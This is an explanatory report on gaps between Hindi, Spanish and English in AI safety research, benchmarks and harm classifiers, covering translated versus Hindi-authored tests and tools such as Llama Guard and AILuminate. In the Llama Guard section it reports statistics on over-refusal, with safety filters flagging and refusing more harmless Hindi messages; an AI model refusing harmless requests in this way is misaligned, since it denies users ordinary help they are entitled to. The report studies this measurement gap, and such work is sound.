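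The difference in paper counts can grow even if other languages' share of papers doesn't shrink. If English-only papers had outnumbered the rest by 10 to 5 in one year and by 166 to 83 in another, the difference would have grown from 5 to 83 while the ratio stayed the same. Yong and colleagues report that other languages gained papers too, but the number of safety findings that researchers have checked only in English has clearly grown fast.

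The survey covered only papers from ACL conferences and workshops with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. It may therefore have missed some Hindi research, such as a paper on hate speech whose abstract used neither word. It also excluded the big machine-learning conferences, which probably makes the field look less focused on English than it is, because Yong and colleagues chose ACL for its variety of languages. They discarded 28 percent of the collected papers as irrelevant, leaving roughly 215 over five years, so the count for any one language in any one year must be small. Pairs of annotators agreed well when they labelled the same papers, with average scores between 0.80 and 0.96.

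The purchasing-power explanation fits Chinese poorly. China has the world's second-largest economy and many AI researchers, so money cannot easily account for a tenfold difference. A preference for English is a more plausible explanation, since a researcher in Beijing who wants an international audience has good reason to use English data. Some of the missing work may also have appeared in Chinese, outside ACL. Japan has such an outlet in the annual conference of its language-processing society, which published 396 papers in 2020, as Blasi and colleagues note.

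It is harder to show that the incentives themselves cause the imbalance. Blasi and colleagues found that the number of languages a paper covers made no noticeable difference to its citations, after allowing for the year, conference and field. Covering Hindi as well as English therefore takes extra work and earns no extra citations, so researchers have little incentive to do it, though they face no citation penalty. The analysis leaves out papers that reviewers rejected, where a penalty would be most likely to appear.

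Researchers from poorer countries report such penalties. Ranathunga and de Silva, writing from Sri Lanka in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022), say that many ACL reviewers distrust methods tested only on a little-known language, so authors eventually stop submitting. Travel is expensive and visas are hard to get. Some workshops welcome the work, but most are not in the indexes that universities use to judge their staff. This is testimony rather than measurement, but it is consistent with Yong and colleagues' finding that safety papers on a single non-English language were 46 percent more likely than English-only papers to appear at a workshop instead of a main conference.

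Academic rewards also affect what happens to data after publication. Ranathunga and de Silva found that only 11 percent of the papers they examined on Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka, had released a dataset publicly. Two groups started separate dictionaries of related words within a few years, and neither finished. Ranathunga and de Silva also repeated Joshi and colleagues' ranking with Hugging Face datasets included, and 87 languages changed class, 84 of them upward. Some of the data a language appears to lack therefore exists, but the usual catalogues omit it or its makers never released it.

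Few researchers who specialise in bias, fairness and ethics work in Asia. Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, found that 27 percent of prolific authors in general topics such as translation worked at Asian institutions, compared with 10 percent of those associated with bias, fairness and ethics. The second group had only 150 people, and the figures do not separate India from the rest of Asia. If safety research resembles these fields, Hindi could have many language specialists but few people who build safety tests.

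A preference for English puts every other language at a disadvantage, so it can explain why English is far ahead of both Spanish and Hindi but not why Spanish is ahead of Hindi. Yong and colleagues found that Spanish, like Chinese and Arabic, appears mostly in studies of many languages at once. In safety research, Spanish and Hindi may be closer to each other than their older datasets suggest.

Incentives can also change. People who contribute a treebank to Universal Dependencies can earn a publication or co-authorship, and Blasi and colleagues credit this with speeding up work across languages. It works best when a small, carefully labelled dataset is enough, but a developer who needs a large one still has to find a sponsor.

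### What the comparisons cannot separate

Several of these causes tend to occur together. Richer countries have more people online, who write more text, which attracts researchers and companies. Ranathunga and de Silva found a correlation of 0.56 between a language's GDP and the number of its Wikipedia articles. A shortage of text is therefore partly a result of low income, and treating the two as separate causes of the Hindi gap would count some of the same influence twice.

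Occhini and colleagues tried to separate the two by combining their many measures into two composite ones. The first mainly reflects internet use, education and human development. The second reflects existing resources, such as datasets, collected web pages and active Wikipedia editors. Both helped to predict the number of models a language has, which suggests that social conditions matter even among languages with similar resources. But languages with more datasets would be expected to have more models, and the analysis compares languages without showing which condition came first.

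Research habits are part of the same feedback loop. A benchmark attracts papers, which draw more researchers to the language, and reviewers come to expect results on that benchmark. English gained its lead when American agencies paid for shared data, so the preference for English may have begun as a result of funding and later become a separate cause of the gap.

Following one language over time avoids some of these difficulties. Between 2010 and 2025, Hindi's script and grammar did not change, and English kept its place in Indian universities. Funding rose sharply, licences became more open, and large Hindi datasets followed. This suggests that money and access explain the gap better than the difficulty of the language does. However, cheap smartphones also brought hundreds of millions more Indians online in those years, increasing both the supply of Hindi text and the demand for Hindi tools,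 so the effect of money and access cannot be isolated.

The role of English in India is the hardest explanation to separate from income, since Indians who speak English also tend to be richer. The next decade may help distinguish the two. If Hindi speakers grow richer and companies respond by labelling much more Hindi, low income was probably the main obstacle. If companies instead offer these new customers mostly English products, or Hindi ones tested only in English, the explanation based on English will look much stronger.

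## Translated benchmarks and benchmarks written in Hindi

A company that wants to show its chatbot works in Hindi needs test questions in Hindi, and the quickest way to get them is to translate an English test. The score then measures whether the model does as well in Hindi as in English on the same problems. Hindi speakers may care more about whether it can handle the problems they bring to it. Both are reasonable meanings of "ability in Hindi", but a model that does well on one can do poorly on the other.

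A translated benchmark puts English questions into Hindi without changing their content. An adapted benchmark keeps the form of each question and the skill it tests, but replaces foreign names, laws, currencies or customs with local ones. A native-authored benchmark is written in Hindi from the start, and its writers choose the subjects as well as the wording.

### One question in three versions

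MMLU, one of the English tests that developers most often translate, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. One question asks which principle the US Supreme Court established in *Marbury v. Madison*. The answer is judicial review, the power of courts to strike down laws that conflict with the constitution. A Hindi test could treat the question in any of these ways:

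| Kind of test | Question | What the model must know |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | मार्बरी बनाम मैडिसन मामले में सर्वोच्च न्यायालय ने कौन-सा सिद्धांत स्थापित किया? ("Which principle did the Supreme Court establish in *Marbury v. Madison*?") | An American case from 1803 |
| Adapted | केशवानंद भारती मामले में सर्वोच्च न्यायालय ने कौन-सा सिद्धांत स्थापित किया? ("Which principle did the Supreme Court establish in the *Kesavananda Bharati* case?") | An Indian case from 1973 |
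| Native-authored | पीएम-किसान योजना में छोटे किसानों को कितने पैसे मिलते हैं? ("How much money do small farmers get under the PM-KISAN scheme?") | Indian farm payments |

The translated question mentions the Supreme Court without naming the country. An American reading the English version would assume the US court, but a Hindi reader would think of India's until the name of the case showed otherwise. A translator who adds "American" makes the question slightly easier than the original. Word choice also affects how natural the question sounds, since सर्वोच्च न्यायालय is formal Hindi and people commonly say सुप्रीम कोर्ट, the English words written in Devanagari. Mistranslations can leave a question with no correct answer, for example if the "plant" in "steel plant" becomes पौधा, the kind that grows in soil.

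The adapted question tests the same skill as the original, matching a famous case to its doctrine. In the Indian case, the court held that Parliament cannot use an amendment to remove the constitution's basic structure. The question's writer has to know both legal systems well enough to find an equivalent case. Scores on the two versions also can't be compared exactly, because nobody knows whether the Indian case is as easy for a model as the American one.

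Someone writing questions in Hindi from the start might not ask about constitutional doctrine. The question about farm payments has no English counterpart, and its answer goes out of date if the government changes the payment. *MILU* (Verma, Khan and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a similar question with MMLU's questions on American government.

Native-authored questions also take the most labour. For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) commissioned 500 questions in each of 31 languages, including Hindi and Spanish. Each question passed through at least four people. A native speaker wrote it about a locally relevant topic from a popular Wikipedia page, a reviewer from a different company checked it, and two more people tried to answer it. The questions were still not equally difficult across languages. Models scored second highest in Tagalog, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog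 writers asked easier questions.

### Errors that translation adds

Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, used Google Translate to translate MMLU into 41 other languages. They preferred it to a chatbot partly because models tend to favour text they generated themselves, which could bias the test. Paid professionals then corrected the Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish versions. They edited an average of 789 questions per language, or 38.5 percent of those they reviewed, which implies they reviewed about 2,050 of MMLU's 14,000 questions in each language. Some edits would only have improved the style, but the rate is high enough that an unchecked translation is a doubtful measure of a model's Hindi.

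Hupkes and Bogoychev compared models' scores on the same questions translated by people and by Google Translate. Every model's average score was lower on the machine translations, by 2 to 34 percent of its score on the human ones. Some of a model's apparent weakness in a language can therefore come from how the test was translated. But the models ranked almost the same on both versions, with a correlation of 0.97. A machine-translated benchmark may be good enough for choosing between two models but misleading about how well either one works.

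Newer projects use reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) used a reasoning model to write three sets of instructions for translating test questions, one emphasising format, one the purpose of the test and one fluent wording. It tried each set with five translation models on 70 items, and the reasoning model helped choose the best combination. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, then translated seven English datasets on safety, conversation and mathematics into eleven languages, including Hindi and Spanish.

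The projected cost was $97 for about 23,000 translated items, less than half a cent each. The output was well-formed, but format checks missed some failures. In 1.2 percent of cases, the supposed translation was still in English.

To check whether translation changed the meaning of safety prompts, Al Sahili and colleagues had another model label each version as harmful or benign without access to the other versions. Its labels for the translation and the English original matched 92.7 percent of the time in Hindi and 94.2 percent in Spanish. A prompt that loses its harmful intent in translation is useless for a safety test, but many of the mismatches could be the model's own errors, since it agreed with the original datasets' labels on only 88.7 percent of the English prompts. When given each translation alongside its source, the model rated 99.6 percent as faithful, which may be too lenient.

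Bilingual reviewers could determine how many translations changed the meaning, but the team had no verified human assessments. It had also chosen its method using only Thai examples. The reasoning model made translation easier to organise, but someone who reads Hindi still needs to check the results.

### American knowledge in a Hindi test

A perfect translation of MMLU would still contain the *Marbury* question. To find out how common such questions are, Singh and colleagues drew 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 2,850 in all. At least three annotators reviewed each question in English and marked whether answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators applied the same label.

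By this rule, 28 percent of the sampled questions were culturally sensitive. Among the questions that required knowledge of a region, 84.9 percent concerned North America or Europe. Western culture received 86.5 percent of the cultural labels and South Asian culture 4 percent. The share of sensitive questions was 68 percent in the humanities but only about 3 percent in science and mathematics. All the sampled questions on "moral scenarios" counted as sensitive, because they have to be answered by American moral standards.

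A model can gain points in "Hindi" by knowing the United States well, even if it knows little about India. The published shares suggest that only a dozen or so of the 2,850 questions concern South Asian culture, so a model that failed every one of them would lose about half a percentage point. Knowledge of the United States is still useful to some Hindi speakers, such as those who study US history.

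Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models on the full sample, on the culturally sensitive questions and on the culturally neutral ones. An average of 5.7 models per language changed rank when only the sensitive questions counted, compared with 3.4 when only the neutral ones did. Chinese and Hindi were among the languages whose rankings changed most.

This comparison probably exaggerates the influence of culture. The neutral questions make up 72 percent of the full sample, so a ranking based on them would resemble the full ranking more closely even if culture made no difference. The sensitive questions also come mostly from the humanities and social sciences, and some models are better at those subjects. The labels are firmer evidence than the changes in rank. They show that a translated MMLU score reflects knowledge of America as well as ability in Hindi, and Singh and colleagues sensibly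 recommend reporting the two groups of questions separately.

### Whether test scores match people's preferences

Researchers have built many benchmarks from text originally written in languages other than English, but developers seldom adopt them, so the tests that companies quote are not representative of what exists. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a model to filter 370,000 papers from 2021 to 2024 and then checked the candidates by hand. They kept 2,024 papers with benchmarks in languages other than English. Of these, 61.4 percent used text in its original language, 13.2 percent used human translation and roughly a fifth used machine translation. But Hupkes and Bogoychev found that nearly all the multilingual tests in frequent use consist of translated English data.

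Wu and colleagues excluded English-only benchmarks, but English was still the most common language because multilingual benchmarks usually include it. Chinese, Spanish and French followed. Hindi ranked lower, even though India was one of the five countries that produced the most benchmarks. This may be partly because Indian researchers, like the government programmes before them, divide their work among many languages.

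Wu and colleagues then asked whether scores agree with people's preferences. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the votes produce a ranking of models. The researchers compared this ranking with the rankings of 30 models on eight widely used tests. They used Spearman's correlation, which without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated.

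| Test | Origin of the questions | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics) | Human translation | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| ARC (science questions) | Machine translation | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Machine translation | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Global-MMLU | Translation with human checks | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| XQuAD (questions about a passage) | Translation | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | Written in Chinese | – | 0.68 |

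CMMLU, a collection of questions from Chinese exams, matched Chinese users' votes better than either translated version of MMLU. Wu and colleagues conclude that local tests are crucial, but the table supports a weaker claim, because the translated mathematics and science tests matched the votes even better. A test's subject seems to matter at least as much as the origin of its questions. The evidence for preferring local tests also comes from one comparison in one language, and with 30 models a correlation of 0.49 is compatible with true values from about 0.15 to 0.72.

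Hindi was not among the five languages in the comparison. In Spanish, human checking of the translation barely changed how well MMLU matched users' preferences, so better Hindi translations of MMLU might not help much either.

### Tests from Indian exams and Indian experts

MILU, a benchmark built by researchers at AI4Bharat and IBM, has 79,617 multiple-choice questions in English and ten Indian languages. The questions come from more than 1,500 Indian exams, including state and national civil service exams. They cover 41 subjects, such as physics, Indian festivals, traditional medicine and government schemes.

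MILU has 14,837 questions in Hindi, more than in any other language, and only 115 of them are translations. GPT-4o translated 3,411 of the 4,099 Punjabi questions from English because the team had found too few originals. The results table therefore lists Hindi scores on almost entirely original questions beside Punjabi scores on mostly translated ones.

Using exams saved the cost of commissioning thousands of questions, since examiners had already written them and subject experts had checked the answers. But the past papers came from public websites, so a model may have seen both questions and answers during training. Many national exams in India also print each question in English and Hindi, so some of MILU's Hindi questions, although they are about India, may be translations.

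When MILU appeared in November 2024, the best model, GPT-4o, scored 78.6 percent in Hindi and 81.8 percent in English. Random guessing would score 25 percent. Models generally did worse on law, governance and the arts than on science. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so these scores are more useful for showing which kinds of Indian questions are hard than for judging current models.

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test that demands written answers. OpenAI recruited 261 Indian experts, including journalists, scholars and a chess grandmaster, who wrote 2,278 questions in eleven languages and Hinglish. The subjects include food, religion, literature and everyday life. For each question the experts also wrote an ideal answer, an English translation and a list of criteria with points attached. Another model marks each response, whose score is

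S = Σ wᵢ mᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. An answer about a temple might earn four points for identifying its style and one for naming the dynasty that built it. If it gets only the style right, it scores 0.8. This measures more than a multiple-choice test can, but it depends on a model grader that can itself make mistakes in Hindi.

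According to the exam-preparation company Adda247, GPT-5 scored highest at the launch in November 2025, with 34.9 percent across all the languages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 34.3 percent and GPT-4o scored 20.3 percent. The scores are low partly because OpenAI tried each question on its strongest models and kept only those that most of the models failed. GPT-5's score therefore does not mean that it would fail two thirds of what Indians ask about their culture. The selection also puts OpenAI's own models at a disadvantage, which makes GPT-5's narrow lead over Gemini hard to interpret.

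OpenAI also warns that scores for different languages are not comparable, because each language has different questions. IndQA is best suited to tracking whether successive models improve in one language. It has no exact Spanish equivalent, but *La Leaderboard*, by Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, ranks models on tests for varieties of Spanish and other languages of Spain and Latin America, so it covers regional differences that a test written only in Madrid would miss.

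### Current results in Hindi and Spanish

On translated questions the best models now do almost equally well in both languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives results on Global-MMLU as a percentage of each model's own English score:

| Model | Spanish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% |

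An earlier version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* put older Claude models at 92.4 to 96.8 percent in Hindi, on a different translation of MMLU. The gap between Hindi and English has clearly shrunk, and for Fable 5.2 it is 0.6 percent, which is too small to mean much. Anthropic left out questions that went unanswered or that its safety classifiers blocked, up to 1.7 percent of the total for any one score. If the excluded questions differed between languages, they could account for the whole gap.

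Other companies' models show a similar pattern. In early 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95 in English and 94 in both Spanish and Hindi, according to Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark Compare Leading LLMs by Language*. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95 in English, 94 in Spanish and 92 in Hindi. These results are based on Global-MMLU Lite, which has only 400 questions per language, half of them culturally sensitive. With that many questions, a score of 93 has a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

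Small models still lose much more accuracy in Hindi. Al Sahili and colleagues gave the same 100 mathematics problems to two open models from 2024. Llama-3.1-8B solved 31 percent in Hindi and 44 percent in English, and Qwen2.5-7B solved 62 percent in Hindi and 74 percent in English. Part of the loss may come from the test's token limit rather than weaker reasoning, because the researchers cut off every answer at the same number of tokens and non-English answers hit that limit more often. Developers who pay by the token or set a similar limit would also be affected.

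Near-equality in the best models therefore doesn't extend to the small, free models that a clinic or start-up might run on its own computers. It also doesn't show that Hindi has caught up in data, because models can score well in Hindi by drawing on what they learned in English, especially when the questions were translated from English.

### Exact comparison and relevant questions

With a faithfully translated test, researchers can compare a model's English and Hindi scores on the same questions, which they cannot do with a test written only in Hindi. If the model gets 95 percent in English and 85 percent in Hindi, harder questions cannot explain the difference.

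To see what a local test loses, let E be a set of questions from English sources, H a set from Hindi sources, and A(Q, l) a model's score on question set Q when someone asks in language l. Comparing an English test with a separate Hindi test gives

A(E, English) − A(H, Hindi) = [A(E, English) − A(H, English)] + [A(H, English) − A(H, Hindi)]

The first bracket is how much harder the Hindi-sourced questions are when all the questions are in English. The second is the effect of asking them in Hindi. GPT-4o's 3.1-point gap on MILU is the sum of the two, and the published scores are not enough to separate them. The model might have understood Hindi as well as English and scored lower only because the Hindi-sourced questions were harder.

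Hupkes and Bogoychev could separate the two effects because they translated questions both into and out of English. In most languages, models did better when asked in the language the question came from. Hindi was an exception: models did reasonably well in it, but better when given the same Indian questions in English. After translation into English, the Hindi questions moved from 14th easiest of the 31 languages to 5th, and the Bengali and Urdu questions also moved up. Hupkes and Bogoychev suggest that the models' command of these languages was a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of the questions.

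Another possible reason is that so much writing about India is in English. Either way, the models had learned some facts about India that Hindi speakers could not get by asking in Hindi. Finding this problem required asking the same questions about India in both Hindi and English. A translation of MMLU would probably miss it, because MMLU asks so little about India. An Indian test only in Hindi would miss it too, because a wrong answer could mean that the model had never learned the fact.

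The same study also contains the best evidence for translated tests. Switching from local questions to translated English ones did not change how the eleven models ranked by average score. However, some models were almost tied, including the top three, whose averages on the local questions were within half a point of one another, so their order means little on either kind of test. The choice of questions mattered much more in individual languages, where it changed a model's score by as much as 22 points.

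A translated test is adequate for deciding which of two very different models is better overall, or whether a model reasons as well in Hindi as in English. It cannot show that a model serves Hindi speakers well, because the test covers few of the subjects they would raise. A test written in Hindi comes closer to supporting that claim, though exam questions and deliberately difficult questions about culture are not a sample of what people ask. Safety tests can also be either translated or written in Hindi, with the added difficulty that some harmful requests make sense only in a particular society.

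### Hindi in Latin letters

Most of these tests leave out romanised and code-mixed Hindi. Exam papers do not use it, and MILU also filtered questions by script, which would tend to remove Hindi in Latin letters. Anthropic advises developers to submit text in its native script rather than transliterated for the best results. Developers can do this when preparing documents but have little control over how customers type.

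Testing a model on the same questions in Devanagari and in Latin letters would show how much the spelling affects its scores. Software can easily produce the Latin version, but the result may not resemble anything people write. It would turn सर्वोच्च न्यायालय into "sarvochch nyayalay", while someone typing on a phone would probably write "supreme court". A model could pass such a test and still do poorly on Hinglish, or fail it because the spelling was artificial.

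There is also no single correct spelling. In the earlier question about a loan, "Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega", six words have at least two plausible spellings, such as "karna" or "krna". That makes at least 64 versions of the sentence, even without replacing any Hindi words with English ones. A benchmark with one version of each question covers only a small part of this variation.

Native speakers who write benchmark questions know which forms of Hindi people use, and OpenAI included Hinglish in IndQA because Indians so often mix languages in conversation. But IndQA's Hinglish questions are different from its Hindi ones, so if a model scores lower in Hinglish, nobody can tell whether the cause is the language mixing or harder questions.

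In a better design, the questions would be written in Hindi, and several speakers would retype each one as they would send it from a phone. The content would stay fixed while the script, spelling and mixture of languages varied as they do in practice. Das and colleagues' results on romanised, mixed text suggest that such a benchmark would reveal real weaknesses. It would cost more than automatic transliteration but much less than writing new questions, because the original answers would still apply.

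## When safety tools and labelled harmful text reached each language

As with benchmarks, a developer who wants software to recognise abuse in Hindi can either translate labelled English examples or collect Hindi ones. Translated examples cover the kinds of abuse that English speakers use but leave out insults specific to India, such as *chapri*, which Tattle Civic Tech's *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024) lists as a derogatory term for people of lower castes.

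People usually trace the word छपरी ("chapri") to a community that built thatched roofs. Many young Indians now use it to mean "tacky", and some don't know its origin. The sentence वह छपरी लगता है ("he looks chapri") could therefore be a joke about a man's sunglasses or an insult to his caste.

### Building a harm detector

A harm detector is a classifier that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. Its developer starts by writing guidelines that tell annotators what to mark. Tattle, an Indian organisation that studies online abuse, began with the United Nations' definition of hate speech, which covers communication that attacks or discriminates against people because of their identity. Under that definition, "he looks chapri" is hateful if it refers to caste. If the guidelines leave caste off the list of identities, the sentence counts as an ordinary insult at most, even if the annotator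 knows it refers to caste.

Several annotators then label each text, and developers often keep the majority's answer. If one of three annotators recognises the caste meaning and the other two know only the slang, the dataset will record the sentence as harmless, with no trace of the disagreement. The industry consortium MLCommons argues in *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) that labels with only two values hide how much people differ, and that people's judgements vary with their demographic and linguistic background. A high kappa doesn't show that the annotators caught the caste meaning, because three annotators who had never heard of the word's origin would agree perfectly.

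During training, the detector produces a number p between 0 and 1 for each text, and the training software adjusts it to reduce

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if the label is "harmful" and 0 if it is "harmless". When y is 0, L is smallest for p close to 0, so a mislabelled caste insult teaches the detector to let similar messages through. English training data will probably not contain "chapri" at all. The detector must then rely on what its underlying model learned about the word from raw text, where it often appears as harmless slang.

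Finally, the developer sets a threshold, and the detector flags every text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless messages. Suppose most English insults score above 0.7 and most Hindi ones score about 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 would work well in English but miss most of the Hindi insults. Lowering it to 0.3 for Hindi might fix this or flag too many harmless messages, and the developer cannot find out which without labelled Hindi text.

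Some abuse contains no insulting words. *Halala* is a practice in which a divorced Muslim woman marries and divorces another man before remarrying her first husband. Tattle's experts discussed how people use the subject to attack Muslims. A question about the law on halala is legitimate, but a joke about a Muslim neighbour's wife may be abuse, so blocking the word would not help. A detector needs examples of both uses, and English datasets probably have few of either.

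The same difficulty affects harms other than hate. In Shaastra's *Marking benchmarks* (2026), a researcher at AI4Bharat asks whether models built in Western societies would recognise common Indian frauds involving UPI, the country's mobile payment system, or Aadhaar, its identity number. A fraud detector trained on American emails might treat a message asking someone to approve a small UPI request as routine.

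### Hindi and Spanish in the same years

Hindi is not far behind Spanish in academic datasets of hateful text. In HatEval, a 2019 competition, systems had to find hatred of women and immigrants in 13,000 English and 6,600 Spanish tweets. The first HASOC competition, run through an Indian research forum the same year, provided about 6,000 posts in Hindi, along with sets in English and German. In 2018, researchers had already labelled aggression in about 15,000 Hindi Facebook posts and comments, written in both Devanagari and Latin letters.

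The best systems scored about 0.81 on Hindi in HASOC and 0.73 on Spanish in HatEval, measured by a version of the F-measure that gives harmful and harmless posts equal weight. These scores do not show that hate is easier to detect in Hindi, because HASOC also counted profanity and general offensiveness, which are often easier to spot than hatred of a particular group. The best English score in HatEval was only 0.65, although English had twice as many tweets as Spanish, so the amount of data did not determine the result.

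HateCheck, an English test from 2021, uses short sentences that each check one ability, such as telling hate speech from a post that quotes it in order to object. A 2022 version covers ten other languages, including Spanish and Hindi.

One widely used commercial tool became available in Hindi later than in English and Spanish. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched its Perspective API in English in 2017. A website sends the API a comment and receives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely readers are to find the comment toxic. Jigsaw added Spanish within about two years and Hindi by 2022, with a separate option for Hinglish.

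Meta released the first Llama Guard, mainly for English, in December 2023 and added Spanish, Hindi and five other languages with Llama Guard 3 in July 2024. PolyGuard covered Spanish and Hindi from the start. *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest detector, which works in English and ten Indian languages but not in Spanish.

The table gives the year each tool reached each language. "By" means the tool may have arrived earlier. AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons.

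| Tool | English | Spanish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval and HASOC | 2019 | 2019 | 2019 |
| HateCheck | 2021 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Perspective API | 2017 | by 2019 | by 2022 |
| Facebook's hate-speech classifiers | by 2018 | by 2020 | 2018 |
| Llama Guard | 2023 | 2024 | 2024 |
| AILuminate | 2024 | Not among the first four languages | In development in June 2026 |
| PolyGuard | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 |
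| IndicGuard | 2026 | – | 2026 |

English was first or joint first in every case. Hindi and Spanish often got safety tools and labelled harmful text at the same time, so the older pattern, in which Spanish had datasets long before Hindi, does not fully hold for safety.

Open safety datasets show a similar pattern. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 text datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. As noted in the first section, 113 of these were only in English. Another ten were only in Chinese. Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean and Swedish had one single-language dataset each, and Spanish had none. The remaining 16 combined English with other languages.

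One dataset is a very small lead, and the review has gaps. Röttger and colleagues started with their own list, asked other researchers for suggestions on Twitter and Reddit, and then followed references, a method that may miss work outside English-speaking networks. They also looked for datasets relevant to large language models, so older collections of hateful posts could fall outside their scope. Still, the review does not support the idea that Spanish has plenty of its own safety data.

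### A classifier that exists and a classifier that works

Facebook's experience in India shows that the launch date of a safety tool can mean little. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed thousands of the company's internal documents. According to one, Facebook lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers, so much anti-Muslim content went unflagged and stayed up. The company told the Associated Press that it had introduced hate-speech classifiers for Hindi in 2018 and Bengali in 2020, and classifiers for violence and incitement in both languages only in 2021.

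Both accounts could be true. The document may refer to incitement, or its author may have considered the existing hate-speech classifier too weak to count. Facebook did not publish the classifier's accuracy in Hindi, so outsiders could not tell. The documents also described a shortage of Hindi data. Hindi is one of the largest languages in Facebook's largest market by users, so commercial importance had evidently not been enough to produce good coverage.

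Meta later published figures by language for Llama Guard 3. On the company's own test set, it reports these results:

| Measure | English | Spanish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-measure | 0.939 | 0.875 | 0.871 |
| False positive rate | 4.0% | 2.3% | 5.0% |

Llama Guard 3 has almost the same F-measure in Spanish and Hindi, and a higher one in English. But its false positive rate, the share of harmless texts it flags, is about 5% in Hindi and 2.3% in Spanish, or about 500 and 230 of every 10,000 harmless messages. This fits the earlier finding that the filter raised over-refusal more in Hindi.

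Most messages a chatbot receives are harmless, so the difference matters. If 1 percent of 10,000 Hindi messages were harmful and the detector caught 87 of those 100, it would also flag about 495 harmless ones. Only 15 percent of the flagged messages would be harmful, compared with 28 percent in Spanish at the same detection rate. Hindi speakers would have more harmless messages refused, even though the two F-measures are nearly the same.

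### AILuminate's Hindi version

MLCommons launched AILuminate in December 2024 and presented the benchmark as a step towards a global standard for AI safety. The test sends a chatbot single messages that invite harmful answers in twelve categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and hate. It has over 24,000 prompts per language, half public for practice and half hidden for the official test. A group of specialised models judges the answers, and people check a small percentage of the verdicts.

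The first version of the AILuminate benchmark was in English. At the launch, MLCommons said that versions in French, Chinese and Hindi would arrive in early 2025. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) lists the same languages. Spanish has more native speakers than Hindi or French but was not included, so Hindi was scheduled before it.

MLCommons had already obtained Hindi prompts from one of its suppliers, but Tattle considered them excessively formal. Tattle also concluded that the supplier had translated the hate prompts from American English, because several concerned prejudice against Black or Jewish people, who are not the main targets of hate in India. The prompts on sex-related crimes were more relevant but missed many of the practices, settings and relationships involved in such crimes in India.

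Tattle won a contract to write 2,000 Hindi prompts in two of the categories, hate and sex-related crimes. It recruited 24 experts, including journalists, social workers, psychologists and campaigners. All were native or fluent Hindi speakers, and many belonged to or worked with groups that often face abuse. They met online for six workshops in September and October 2024. Tattle paid them for each workshop and set money aside for psychological support, which some used.

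The experts wrote fewer than half of the prompts outright:

| Source of the prompt | Hate | Sex-related crimes |
|---|---|---|
| An expert wrote it | 359 | 493 |
| The team wrote it from a stereotype that an expert described | 223 | – |
| The team wrote it | – | 96 |
| The team filled in a template | 419 | 274 |
| Software or a language model helped to generate it | – | 150 |

A template is a sentence with gaps, which the team filled with different groups, slurs or crimes. This produces prompts quickly, but many of them are similar. The experts did not review each other's work because time and money were short. Tattle's staff checked that each prompt fitted its category, but Tattle reports no agreement score.

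The set still covers much that a translation would miss. Religion was the main target in 228 of the hate prompts and caste in 131. The experts also found places where MLCommons' rules did not suit India. Those rules treat plain facts about a sex-related crime as safe, but in India it is illegal to identify the victim of such a crime or to reveal the sex of a fetus, so a factual answer could break the law. Tattle added prompts that ask for such facts.

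Experts could type prompts in Devanagari, English or romanised Hindi, and some sent them from their phones over WhatsApp. A translator then converted everything to Devanagari, which made the set less realistic because it removed any romanised, mixed Hindi. The experts had probably produced some, and safety tests usually lack it.

Tattle finished its work in late 2024, in time for the planned release. MLCommons released the French version in February 2025, but no Hindi version followed. That May, MLCommons (2025) announced a partnership with NASSCOM, India's technology trade association, to develop Hindi benchmarks specific to India. It also released trial results for Chinese.

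In June 2026, about a year after the partnership began, MLCommons still listed Hindi as "in development" on the benchmark's web page and offered results only in English and French. On another page, however, MLCommons says that Tattle's prompts went into a "v1.0 Hindi benchmark". A set of Hindi prompts may therefore exist without any published grades.

Neither page explains the delay. Tattle's 2,000 prompts would cover two of the twelve categories, and the test also needs models that can judge answers in Hindi. Checking those models requires Hindi answers labelled by people. Ghosh and colleagues name a lack of suitable automatic judges as an obstacle for African languages.

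AILuminate's grades may also not be comparable across languages, because it rates each chatbot against a reference system. "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as the reference. Suppose the reference violated the rules in 1 percent of its English answers and 4 percent of its Hindi ones. A chatbot with a 4 percent violation rate in both languages would be rated "Good" in Hindi and "Poor" in English. MLCommons would have to fix this or explain it clearly before buyers could compare the two grades.

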